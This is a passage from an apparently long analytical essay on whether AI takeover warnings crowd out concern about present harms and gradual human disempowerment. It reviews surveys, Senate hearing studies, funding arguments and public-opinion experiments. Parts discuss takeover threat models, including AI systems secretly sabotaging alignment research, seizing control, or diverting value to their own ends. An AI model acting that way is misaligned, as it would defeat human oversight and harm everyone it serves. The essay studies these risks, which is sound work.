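Finally, he considered a popular comparison with environmentalism: people who defend talk of extinction sometimes point out that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing or the loss of birds. Grunewald was less sure, because air pollution contributes to about one death in ten worldwide and comes largely from the same emissions as climate change. One could argue that campaigners chose the harder cause and neglected people who are dying now. Santosh Harish, asked about this in an interview, didn't think climate change had been a distraction, since rich countries took it up after controlling air pollution and poor countries never forgot about air pollution. Deaths from air pollution have fallen as a share of all deaths, but Grunewald pointed out that this could have happened even if climate campaigns had slowed the improvement.

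Together, the five kinds of evidence gave him "some reason to think" that concern about existential risk had not yet taken attention or resources from present harms. By the end, he also no longer thought the question was important. He argued that if people could agree on how large each risk was, they would have little left to argue about when it came to distraction.

### Why one worry might feed another

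Scott Alexander's blog post *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* had earlier suggested a reason to expect results like Grunewald's. Alexander was answering readers who defended the economist Daron Acemoglu's dismissal of long-term AI risk. In economics, two goods are complements if buying more of one makes people want more of the other, as with printers and ink. They are substitutes if buying more of one makes people want less of the other, as with butter and margarine. Causes can be complements too. Nobody tells campaigners against police brutality to worry about faked evidence instead, because each scandal makes the public more willing to believe the other. Causes with nothing in common hardly affect each other. For takeover stories to crowd out concern about present harms, the two would have to be similar enough to compete but not similar enough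 to help each other, and Alexander struggled to think of another pair of causes like that.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a similar case. Learning a new reason to fear something rarely makes the old reasons seem weaker, so Mowshowitz thinks we should presume that a claim of distraction is false unless someone shows otherwise. Survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, which the University of Zurich publicised in 2025, support this as far as public opinion goes. Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, has publicly admitted being wrong. Narayanan distinguishes distraction of individuals from distraction of the coalitions that lobby for laws, and thinks events since the 2023 executive order are evidence against both. The safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they are generally unwilling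 to work together.

Ordinary opinion surveys also find that people who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), researchers asked Americans how concerned they were about eight possible results of AI, including a threat to their own job. The answers were consistent enough to combine into a single scale, with a reliability score of 0.87 out of 1. This doesn't show that one worry causes another, since an anxious person may worry about everything.

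*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compares how registered US voters and AI experts view AI risks. Voters tended to link misuse to political and economic risks, and those risks to catastrophe, while experts treated the likelihoods of these risks as more independent of one another. If worry about one risk spreads to the risks people link with it, this should happen more easily among the public than among the specialists who choose research projects and advise funders.

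Safety and ethics researchers have good reasons to cooperate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) points out that safety researchers who study the inner workings of models and ethics researchers who call for transparency are both dealing with systems that people can't see into, but it also describes the two fields as silos. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) maps the overlaps in more detail and identifies subjects studied almost entirely by one side, such as software that manages workers (ethics) and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning (safety). When researchers don't study each other's problems, concern about those problems can't spread far between them.

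### The limits of the evidence for complements

After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, nearly everything to do with AI received more attention, and this shared growth could hide displacement. In Grunewald's own table, for example, searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the burst of spring 2023, more than for any of his other topics. Yet copyright was also the topic on which existential risk had the most negative estimated effect. If that estimate is right, interest in copyright would have grown even faster without the extinction warnings.

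Grunewald tried to solve the problem with a model that separated interest in existential risk from interest in AI in general. This works only if no other hidden cause affected both interest in existential risk and interest in the topic he was measuring. Suppose a group of famous novelists had sued an AI company in a month when nobody was talking about extinction. Searches for copyright would have been high while searches for existential risk were low, and the model would have wrongly indicated that one was holding the other back. A different coincidence could have hidden a real conflict. Grunewald made no such correction for followers and grants, and he didn't compare them with those of similar people or organisations whose audiences and funders had never heard the takeover story.

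His study also provides very little evidence about gradual erosion. All of his topics concerned present harms, military uses of AI, or the people and organisations that work on them, and Kulveit and colleagues did not publish *Gradual Disempowerment* until 13 months later. He could not test whether takeover stories displace concern about misuse either, because he counted catastrophic misuse, such as an attempt to build a pathogen with AI, as part of existential risk, the supposed distraction.

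Alexander's argument about money has a similar gap, because it doesn't rule out competition between takeover and gradual disempowerment for the same fund's money. He pointed out that people who pay for work on long-term AI risk would not otherwise give to projects on unemployment or biased algorithms. If the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the main donors at the time, stopped paying for AI research, it would probably move the money to nuclear war or pandemics. This is a good reply to someone who hopes to redirect the fund's money to algorithmic bias. But Alexander's one believable example of competition was over a single funder's money. In it, a charity with money set aside for disability must choose between looking for cures and supporting people who are disabled now.

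Mowshowitz accepts the point more openly. He thinks that concerns about present harms and existential risks mostly don't conflict, except when someone has to divide a limited budget, but that concerns about different existential risks do conflict. People who fear that governments or companies will become too powerful often want AI to be spread widely. Mowshowitz thinks they tend to assume that the systems will obey their owners, and that their proposals often run into the problem of gradual disempowerment as well. So even by the account of one of its advocates, the case that these concerns complement each other is weakest for takeover and gradual erosion.

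Mowshowitz also believes that a kind of displacement happens in the opposite direction. In his view, people worried about extinction found it harder to get a hearing because many US officials came to associate the word "safety" with AI ethics, which they disliked. If he is right, concern about one AI risk can discredit concern about another by association, even when attention and money aren't scarce.

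### The argument that interests set the agenda

One sceptical position is that AI companies would get much of what they want under any story of AI risk. It is more sceptical than the common suggestion from the industry's critics that takeover stories serve companies. It rests on the theory of regulatory capture, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes as the process by which an industry comes to dominate the agencies or legislatures that are supposed to oversee it. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory, wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few firms own most of the resources.

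Companies can also use national rivalry to influence the debate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how AI companies cited competition with other countries when asking for lighter rules at home, and how members of Congress repeated the reasoning. This argument can fit either picture of disaster. A company can warn that a hostile superintelligence might seize power and conclude that a careful American firm should build the technology first. It can also warn of slow decline and blame it on falling behind China.

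Companies also influence the research that governments rely on. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines an article calling for AI policy based on science and evidence. Five of the article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies, including Meta's vice president for AI research. A legislator might reasonably have mistaken it for advice from disinterested scientists.

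The best evidence that industry can do this without a takeover story comes from an earlier debate about privacy. The legal scholar Ari Waldman looked at more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings held between 2015 and 2020 and found that executives at every one presented privacy as a matter of individual choice and control. That definition let their companies go on collecting data as long as users had clicked to agree. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, often adopted the industry's own practices as suitable standards in its reports.

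### Leach's study of six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, cites Waldman's work and asks whether something similar happened with AI. Leach examines six hearings on "Oversight of AI" that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of recorded testimony. Three hearings were about rules and legislation in general, and the others dealt with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders.

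Leach first listed the witnesses and the interests they represented, then sorted their testimony into themes, statement by statement. Each statement was usually about three lines of transcript. Leach looked for widely shared beliefs that rested either on familiar ideas of technological progress or on the industry's version of the public interest. To show why such beliefs matter, Leach retells a case from the political theorist Langdon Winner. University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester that helped large farms and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When an organisation representing farmworkers sued over the use of public money, many people dismissed the opponents as enemies of progress before anyone had weighed the harm, because they believed that technology is neutral.

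Three shared beliefs stood out in the Senate hearings. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Companies usually described these as possibilities, but senators tended to drop the qualifications and talk as though cures for cancer were on their way. The second was that AI is inevitable, which made a pause seem pointless even to a senator who thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years off. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies are building the technology in line with American values, and that heavy regulation would be un-American or would help China.

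These findings suggest another explanation for the neglect of present harms. In Leach's account, senators overlooked discrimination and environmental damage mainly because the promised benefits seemed so much larger. Those benefits also made any risk look worth taking, which weakened the response to more extreme dangers. Optimism about AI may therefore have displaced concern about both biased software and takeover.

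Leach's description of the witnesses needs correcting, though. Leach writes in the abstract that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and in the text that ten of sixteen were industry representatives, but elsewhere gives the number who testified as 21, which matches the appendix. Only eight of the 21 (38%) are labelled just "tech industry". Adding people with a second current label, such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who appears under both academia and industry, brings the total to 11. Adding former industry staff brings it to 13, or 62%, about the same share as ten of sixteen. But that count includes William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, and Helen Toner, by then at Georgetown University, and it would be strange to assume that either was there to speak for the industry.

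The journalism hearing also complicates the idea of industry control. Three of its four witnesses came from media companies or their trade associations, whose commercial interests can conflict with those of AI developers. None of the quotations that Leach links to a particular hearing comes from that one or from the hearing with insiders, so the examples don't show whether the three beliefs were just as common in those two hearings.

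The method also can't show that company and national interests mattered more than takeover stories, though the study makes a good case that those interests influenced how senators thought about regulation. Leach set out to find beliefs that favoured the industry and reports three, without counting how often witnesses expressed them or how often they talked about takeover, misuse or slow loss of control. A hearing could have included an hour of warnings about superintelligence and still produced the same three themes.

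### Institutions matter more than either picture

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have spent several years arguing against both hopeful and fearful visions of superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they objected that both sides treat AI as something like a separate species, when it might change the world as electricity did. They developed the idea with Rishi Bommasani, who had led the evidence-based policy article with the undisclosed company ties. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change.

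Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether someone takes AI's potential seriously and whether that person takes seriously the obstacles between a new ability and its effects on society. Many AI executives take the potential seriously but not the obstacles, which they expect superintelligence to remove. Kapoor and colleagues were surprised to find some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same group. These critics fear what the executives hope for, but they also focus on the pace of the technology and see slowing it as the main way to keep people safe. Others see the obstacles clearly but want to keep existing professions and rules as they are.

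In medicine, for example, an enthusiast might say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic might reply that new drugs will still need years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials but want to know how to make them faster without making them less safe. They recommend a similar approach to danger, treating alignment as only one defence among many. They see resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the most neglected defence. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026) similarly complains that people have concrete plans for building and aligning powerful AI but say little about preparing society for it.

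Kapoor and colleagues argue that executives and many of their opponents share an assumption about what matters, so a debate between them can leave institutions out even if neither side is acting in bad faith. Unlike Leach, they don't say that companies have captured the debate. They have a stake in the answer, because their essay announces a new nonprofit, STABL, that will work on institutions and resilience.

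Their argument is strongest where hospitals, courts or schools would have to adopt AI, and weaker for AI research itself, which companies can automate on their own computers without waiting for a regulator. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously but think progress is slower than it looks, because AI does much better on tasks with answers that are easy to check. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

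Kulveit and colleagues would raise a more basic objection. Kapoor and colleagues describe institutions as stabilizing but in need of serious reform. If institutions serve people largely because they depend on human work, however, AI could remove their reason to reform. A government might be very resilient to cyberattacks and pandemics and still lose its incentive to serve its citizens. Better institutions would help against gradual erosion only if people could keep control of them after human work was no longer needed.

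### What each view predicts

If worrying about one AI risk makes people worry more about others, legislators who hear about takeover should ask more about jobs, surveillance and other dangers, and the total time they spend on AI risk should grow. If interests set the agenda, the choice of witnesses should affect what legislators discuss more than the popularity of any story does. Promises of benefits and warnings about China should come up whether a hearing is about superintelligence or deepfakes, and should become less common when fewer witnesses have something to gain from them.

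The two views also lead to different predictions about safety frameworks, the rules that companies publish for testing their most advanced models and for responding when those models become dangerous. On the complements view, a company that starts by planning for takeover would add other risks as its staff learn more, perhaps including the slow loss of human influence. On the interests view, frameworks would favour dangers that a company can test for in its own models and that also worry national security officials, such as help with biological weapons. They would cover little of the harm from selling a successful product, such as the replacement of workers, and companies would loosen their commitments when a competitor gets ahead.

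Grants are the clearest test, because some funders have no AI product to sell. If worries about AI reinforce each other, foundations that came to AI through the takeover story should later give more money to work on gradual erosion, without cutting their other AI funding. If funders' interests matter most, the larger difference should be between types of funder. Companies would pay for research that makes their systems more reliable and easier to sell, governments would pay for security, and independent foundations would support a wider range of work than either. A foundation with no commercial stake that still gave nearly all its AI money to research on takeover would be evidence against both views.

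## The view that takeover deserves priority on its merits

Takeover may get more attention than gradual erosion because it deserves more. Someone who has weighed both risks carefully could still want most of the money to go to preventing takeover. They might think that takeover is more likely or will come sooner, that nobody could undo it, and that preventing it takes technical research that has to be ready beforehand, whereas slow problems would give people time to respond once they saw them. On this view, the uneven funding reflects a judgement about risk, and critics who call the focus on takeover a distraction have to show where that judgement is wrong.

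Tom Davidson, who has also studied how a small group could use AI to stage a coup, makes most of this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Collins describes the piece as "rough notes" in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026), and Davidson admits spending only a couple of days on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. But some of the paper's co-authors replied in the comments, and their exchange with Davidson makes it much clearer what the two sides disagree about.

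### How likely each outcome is

Davidson can imagine all humans losing power in a world that has solved the technical problem of alignment, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Davidson's main reason is that people will still own the machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose economic influence when they lose their wages. Davidson answers that if AI systems earn no wages either, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, anyone can copy them, so competition should push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on. They would have nothing left to save, and governments could tax them if they did.

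Davidson is equally doubtful about the state. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and with truthful superhuman advisers they would know if they were about to lose control. They are few enough to negotiate, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Davidson expects them to keep their power while most other people lose theirs.

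Some of the concentration of power Davidson fears would come from coups, which are a form of misuse. But he also describes a slower route, in which elites let markets and competition take their course and most people lose their influence without anyone seizing power. For everyone outside the elite, that is gradual erosion. Davidson finds it much more convincing than the most extreme version of the story, in which the elite loses power too, so the tenfold discount applies only to that version.

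It also leaves out worlds in which alignment is only partly solved, so that AI systems don't seek power but don't quite serve human interests either. Davidson thinks this possibility deserves some attention but doubts that it would last, because millions of AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, would be working on alignment. If they were reasonably well aligned, each generation would align the next one better. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be takeover.

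Jan Kulveit replied that owning something on paper is different from controlling it. Britain's tax agency is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has little say over the money it collects. Kulveit expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution rather than the person who nominally runs it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed. On this reading, the history of the monarchy looks more like a violent takeover in a few countries, followed by peaceful surrender in the rest.

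In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud gave an example that avoids this objection. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections. They could see the new industries growing, yet most of them got little of the new wealth, and no one had to attack them. The example is better evidence that humans could lose relative influence than that they could be ruined, since by Duvenaud's account the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer. He concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't go on collecting a small share of the machines' income forever.

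Davidson also tried to write the best version of the story he was criticising. In it, around 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and anyone who wants to keep up has to use AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create to their own purposes. People adopt beliefs that excuse this and avoid AI systems that tell them the truth about it. Governments would like to agree on limits, but no country will let a rival's AI inspect its systems, for fear of giving away secrets. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still thought things were unlikely to go that far.

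Duvenaud puts the chance of doom at 70% to 80%, by which he means that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100. The interviewer had asked him to divide the risk between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave one figure for both, so his estimate is consistent with Davidson's ratio. A total of 77%, for example, could consist of 70 percentage points from misaligned AI and 7 from gradual disempowerment.

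Much of Duvenaud's figure also comes from a judgement about what would count as a bad outcome. He expects that competition will replace humans with something that grows faster and probably cares about little else. If he thought a future of flourishing competition was good in itself, he would put the chance of doom at only 5% or 10%. Two people who agree on what will happen could therefore give very different estimates of doom.

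The probability of takeover is uncertain too. The philosopher Adam Bales concludes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. There are no past cases from which to derive either probability.

Timing gives takeover a stronger claim to priority. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, but warns that other failures could come earlier and faster. If AI systems seized control in 2030, a plan to prevent the slow decline of human influence by 2060 would no longer matter. This is a good reason to work on takeover first, but gradual erosion, which Mowshowitz thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long, becomes more important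 as that work succeeds.

### Whether slow problems can wait

Davidson argues that by the time people noticed a takeover or a coup, it might be too late to stop, and whoever was behind it would be fighting back. Gradual disempowerment would give people more time to respond, and they would understand it better as it developed and could use powerful AI to help. In the extreme case, where all humans were losing power, everyone would have a reason to act. Davidson concludes that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can be left for later.

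This holds only if people can still act when the time comes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in the economy, culture and the state feed one another, and one co-author complained that Davidson had looked at the economy in isolation. Davidson asked why the three wouldn't keep one another healthy, since they start out healthy. The question is fair because a feedback loop strengthens whatever change comes first, good or bad. Kulveit and colleagues expect the first change to be bad because AI removes the need for human work, which has helped keep all three serving people. Davidson thinks human ownership will be enough to replace it.

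Duvenaud describes the problem as a race between improving coordination and declining human influence. Humans now have a lot of influence over the world but coordinate badly. AI should make coordination easier, for instance by helping countries verify that their rivals are keeping an agreement, but it also reduces human influence. If that influence disappears first, the better tools will arrive too late for humans to use them. Anyone who waits for clear evidence of disempowerment risks starting work when people have the least power to act.

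The helpful AI that Davidson counts on may not be available to everyone either. Duvenaud doubts that a government would let citizens have AI systems that could organise a really effective protest against it. He thinks officials might keep fully obedient systems for themselves and leave everyone else with limited versions. The early signs could also mislead people, because services would get cheaper and better. Duvenaud compares people in that position to a turkey that takes each meal as further proof of the farmer's good intentions.

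Gradual erosion could also become irreversible. Takeover differs mainly in how long people would have before they lost the chance to recover. An individual might lose that chance as soon as work disappeared. One of the paper's co-authors pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If everyone depended on investments or government payments, a single theft or policy change could do permanent damage.

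Erosion may also make takeover easier, which makes it harder to deal with the two separately. Duvenaud imagines someone going on the radio and claiming to be the new president. Today, people can phone soldiers they know to find out whether it's true. If a few administrators controlled an army of robots, nobody outside that group could easily check, and the plotters would have no soldiers to win over. A hostile AI system would benefit from the same weakness. Even a funder who cared only about sudden takeover would then have a reason to pay for some work on keeping people involved in government and the armed forces.

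### Whether people would resist

Another argument for paying less attention to gradual erosion is that people would resist it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues as technologically deterministic, meaning that technology determines what happens and society merely adapts. According to Jedlička, both include feedback that increases the risks but none that limits them. They treat people as onlookers, although periods of rapid technological change have repeatedly produced organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to poison training data and the Hollywood writers' dispute of 2023.

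Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls companies more tightly, so AI may spread at different speeds and with different results. Jedlička describes a possible "social singularity," in which the expectation of an AI breakthrough causes a social upheaval large enough to change how AI develops or prevent the breakthrough.

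The criticism fits the published scenarios better than it fits Duvenaud's interview, where he said good AI advice and better coordination would work against disempowerment and it wasn't clear which side would win. Resistance can also fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a government that puts down a revolt may end up stronger for decades. So the criticism is a good reason to expect a more violent and uneven decline than the scenarios describe, but a weaker reason to expect no decline.

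The example of the Hollywood writers doesn't much help the case for waiting either. The writers had bargaining power because studios needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of dependence. Resistance would therefore probably work best early on, before most people saw a need for it.

Jedlička's objection also applies to takeover scenarios, though less to the takeover itself than to the years before it. Jedlička says that many conventional accounts of AI risk also neglect social processes, but suggests that *AI 2027* may be closer to reality in one respect because it includes a race between the United States and China and the conflicts that follow. A takeover that lasted a few days would leave the public little time to organise. But in the years before it, companies would have to keep building stronger systems, governments would have to let them, and workers would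 have to keep the data centres running. A strong enough backlash could stop this work before any AI system was able to seize control, and warnings about takeover might help to cause such a backlash. Jedlička doesn't rule out takeover attempts, which could happen whatever the public thought.

### Whether early work would help

The best argument for putting takeover first is probably that preventing it requires technical work in advance. Developers can't simply release a system that might be deceiving them, see what goes wrong and correct it. They need reliable methods before they build it, and they can test those methods on the models they already have.

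It's much less clear what early work on gradual erosion should consist of. An 80,000 Hours profile of the problem lists the possible lack of good solutions as one reason to give it lower priority. Duvenaud admits that progress is hard, and some of the obvious remedies could backfire. Workshop Labs, a start-up he advises, plans to offer people AI assistants that learn from each user's data, so that people would own the systems that replaced them and collect the wages. Duvenaud worries that this could speed up disempowerment by encouraging everyone to automate themselves. Better coordination tools carry a similar risk, because they may be easier for AI systems to use than for humans.

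Some projects look more manageable. Duvenaud is working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, on language models trained only on text written before a certain date. Researchers could have a model trained on text up to 1930 predict the headlines of 1940 to see which forecasting methods work. They could then apply those methods to the present and compare the likely results of different policies. The hardest part so far has been keeping later information out of the training data, since a single mislabelled document can reveal later events.

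One of the Kulveit et al. authors has also published a list of research projects, and expects a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. That suggests the field still has useful work that can be done quickly. But a funder can't tell from this how much the work would reduce the risk, and a field can produce many useful papers without making a disaster any less likely.

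### What the next dollar would do

Even a funder who accepted Davidson's tenfold ratio would not know how to divide the money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that takeover has a 10% chance and receives $100 million, while gradual erosion has a 1% chance and receives $2 million. Suppose also that the two outcomes would be equally bad and equally hard to prevent, and that returns fall in proportion to spending, so an extra dollar does half as much good in a field with twice the money.

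Under that last assumption, each doubling of a field's budget removes the same fraction of its risk. If the fraction is one tenth, another $100 million for takeover would lower that risk by one percentage point. Another $2 million for gradual erosion would lower that risk by a tenth of a point, or $20 million per point. The next dollar would do five times as much good on gradual erosion, even though takeover is ten times more likely.

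The result depends on other assumptions as well as likelihood. If gradual erosion is five times harder to reduce than takeover, the next dollar does equal good in either field. The last row of the table shows the result if two of the ten percentage points of takeover risk exist only because erosion has first weakened society, and work on erosion reduces those two points at the same rate as it reduces erosion risk.

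| Assumption | Good done by the next dollar on gradual erosion, compared with takeover |
|---|---|
| Both risks are equally hard to reduce | 5 times as much |
| Gradual erosion is five times harder to reduce | The same |
| Gradual erosion is ten times harder to reduce | Half as much |
| Both are equally hard to reduce, and erosion makes takeover more likely | 15 times as much |

The advantage of gradual erosion would also shrink as its funding grew. If the two risks were equally hard to reduce, the advantage would disappear once work on gradual erosion had $10 million, and takeover would still be receiving ten times as much. A heavy focus on takeover is therefore easy to defend in this example, but the existing ratio of 50 to 1 needs a further argument. A funder could argue that gradual erosion is at least five times harder to reduce, that it would do less damage, or that the same money would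 achieve more if spent ten years from now. The assumption about returns could also be wrong, because a field with very few trained researchers may not be able to use extra money well at first.

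## What experiments show about audiences

The crowding-out claim rests partly on the testable idea that people who hear a catastrophic story about AI become less concerned about its other harms. Since 2024, several teams have run experiments on members of the public. Most studied which warnings persuade people, but two political scientists at the University of Zurich studied how a catastrophic warning affects people's other concerns.

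### Catastrophic headlines and everyday harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Another group read about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about the benefits of AI, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all the headlines would have the same tone.

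Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how far AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. This question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 the researchers asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. Study 3 included all three questions.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. The P-values in brackets give the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. They are adjusted for the number of tests, because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance and, at the usual cut-off of 0.05, three or four would seem to succeed by luck alone.

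| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, on a scale of 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, on a scale of 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
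| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Ratings for immediate harm also rose slightly, as Scott Alexander's argument about complementary causes would predict, though only the rise in Study 1 remains significant after the adjustment.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. If it is real, people who had read about extinction still believed AI would cause immediate harms but thought those harms mattered less, which is close to what the critics fear. Study 3 repeated the question and found a small rise instead. Judging from its unadjusted P-value of 0.45, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. The simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so any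 such distraction is probably slight.

Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, and rated the impact of the two about equally. Anyone picturing human extinction would normally rate its impact higher, so many participants may have had something milder in mind.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that talk about distant dangers distracts people from current ones. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that such talk doesn't automatically make people less alert to current dangers.

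The result is better evidence against absolute crowding out than against relative crowding out. On the five-point scale in Study 3, belief in existential harm rose by 0.25 and belief in immediate harm by 0.12, so the gap between them narrowed a little. People rating risks also don't have to choose between them. Someone can give bias, job losses and extinction nine out of ten each, but a legislator with limited time has to pick one to work on. The first two studies also asked participants to rank risks, but the article's tests of the distraction hypothesis use only the ratings.

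### Limited worry and limited attention

The distraction hypothesis is a special case of an older idea in psychology, the finite pool of worry. The idea is that people can only worry so much, so a new fear reduces their existing ones. The psychologist Elke Weber helped popularize it in research on climate change.

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a good test because it gave almost everyone an enormous new worry within weeks. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) compared British surveys from before and during the pandemic and found little sign that it had weakened concern about the climate. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), by a team that included Weber, similarly found that people who grew more worried about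 the virus did not generally grow less worried about other threats. However, as people paid more attention to COVID, they paid less to climate change.

If AI risks work the same way, takeover stories could reduce news coverage of surveillance without making anyone less concerned about it. The Zurich experiments couldn't detect this because the researchers chose what each group read. Outside an experiment, an editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased hiring software, so readers never see it.

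### Which warnings make people want to act

Campaigners want to know what would persuade people to sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. A typical respondent saw each message about three times.

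Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to misuse, did moderately well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method measures only relative appeal, so a message that always loses to one about children could still persuade many people who heard it alone. The wording of a single message can also affect a whole theme's score. The mental-health theme scored lower because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Respondents picked the theme's other two messages as best about as often as worst.

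Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The trial tested 11 arguments about AI's harms, including job losses, algorithmic bias, surveillance and human extinction. According to the lab's account in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, arguments about AI's environmental impact made people most willing to act. Job losses, which people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower, and extinction came last.

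Anger was more strongly associated with willingness to act than fear or anxiety was. But the researchers could assign people an argument but not an emotion, so anger may accompany willingness to act without causing it.

The two rankings differ less on jobs than they seem to, because Trippenbach and colleagues' list of themes did not include the environment. Both studies put extinction at the bottom, using different methods in different countries, so that result is more believable than it would be from either study alone.

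Both teams have a stake in how people campaign on AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* has four authors, two from the Seismic Foundation, one from the agency Blue State and one from the Centre for Future Generations. They want to mobilise the public, and they hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to laws, such as compulsory testing before release, that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail, but they did have a reason to hope that another message would work.

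Social Change Lab's interests are more mixed. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. Many of those campaigners would have preferred the extinction argument to do better. But the proposal also lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent donors. That fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI, and the ZNetwork article uses the trial to urge climate funders to do the same. Random assignment keeps differences between participants from biasing the comparison, but it can't correct for some arguments being written more skilfully than others.

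Neither study measured whether one warning weakens another. Their results do make one version of the crowding-out claim less plausible. If warnings about extinction are the least likely to get people to act, they are unlikely to be drawing large numbers of volunteers away from campaigns about jobs or data centres. Campaigners who choose to warn about extinction could still be wasting their effort.

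### Why a memorable story can leave people unmoved

These results may seem surprising, because takeover makes a good story. The usual reason for expecting good stories to distort people's sense of risk is the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, so news of a plane crash can make flying seem more dangerous than driving. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made the related point that the wonderful stories in books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make superintelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", but don't make it the greatest risk.

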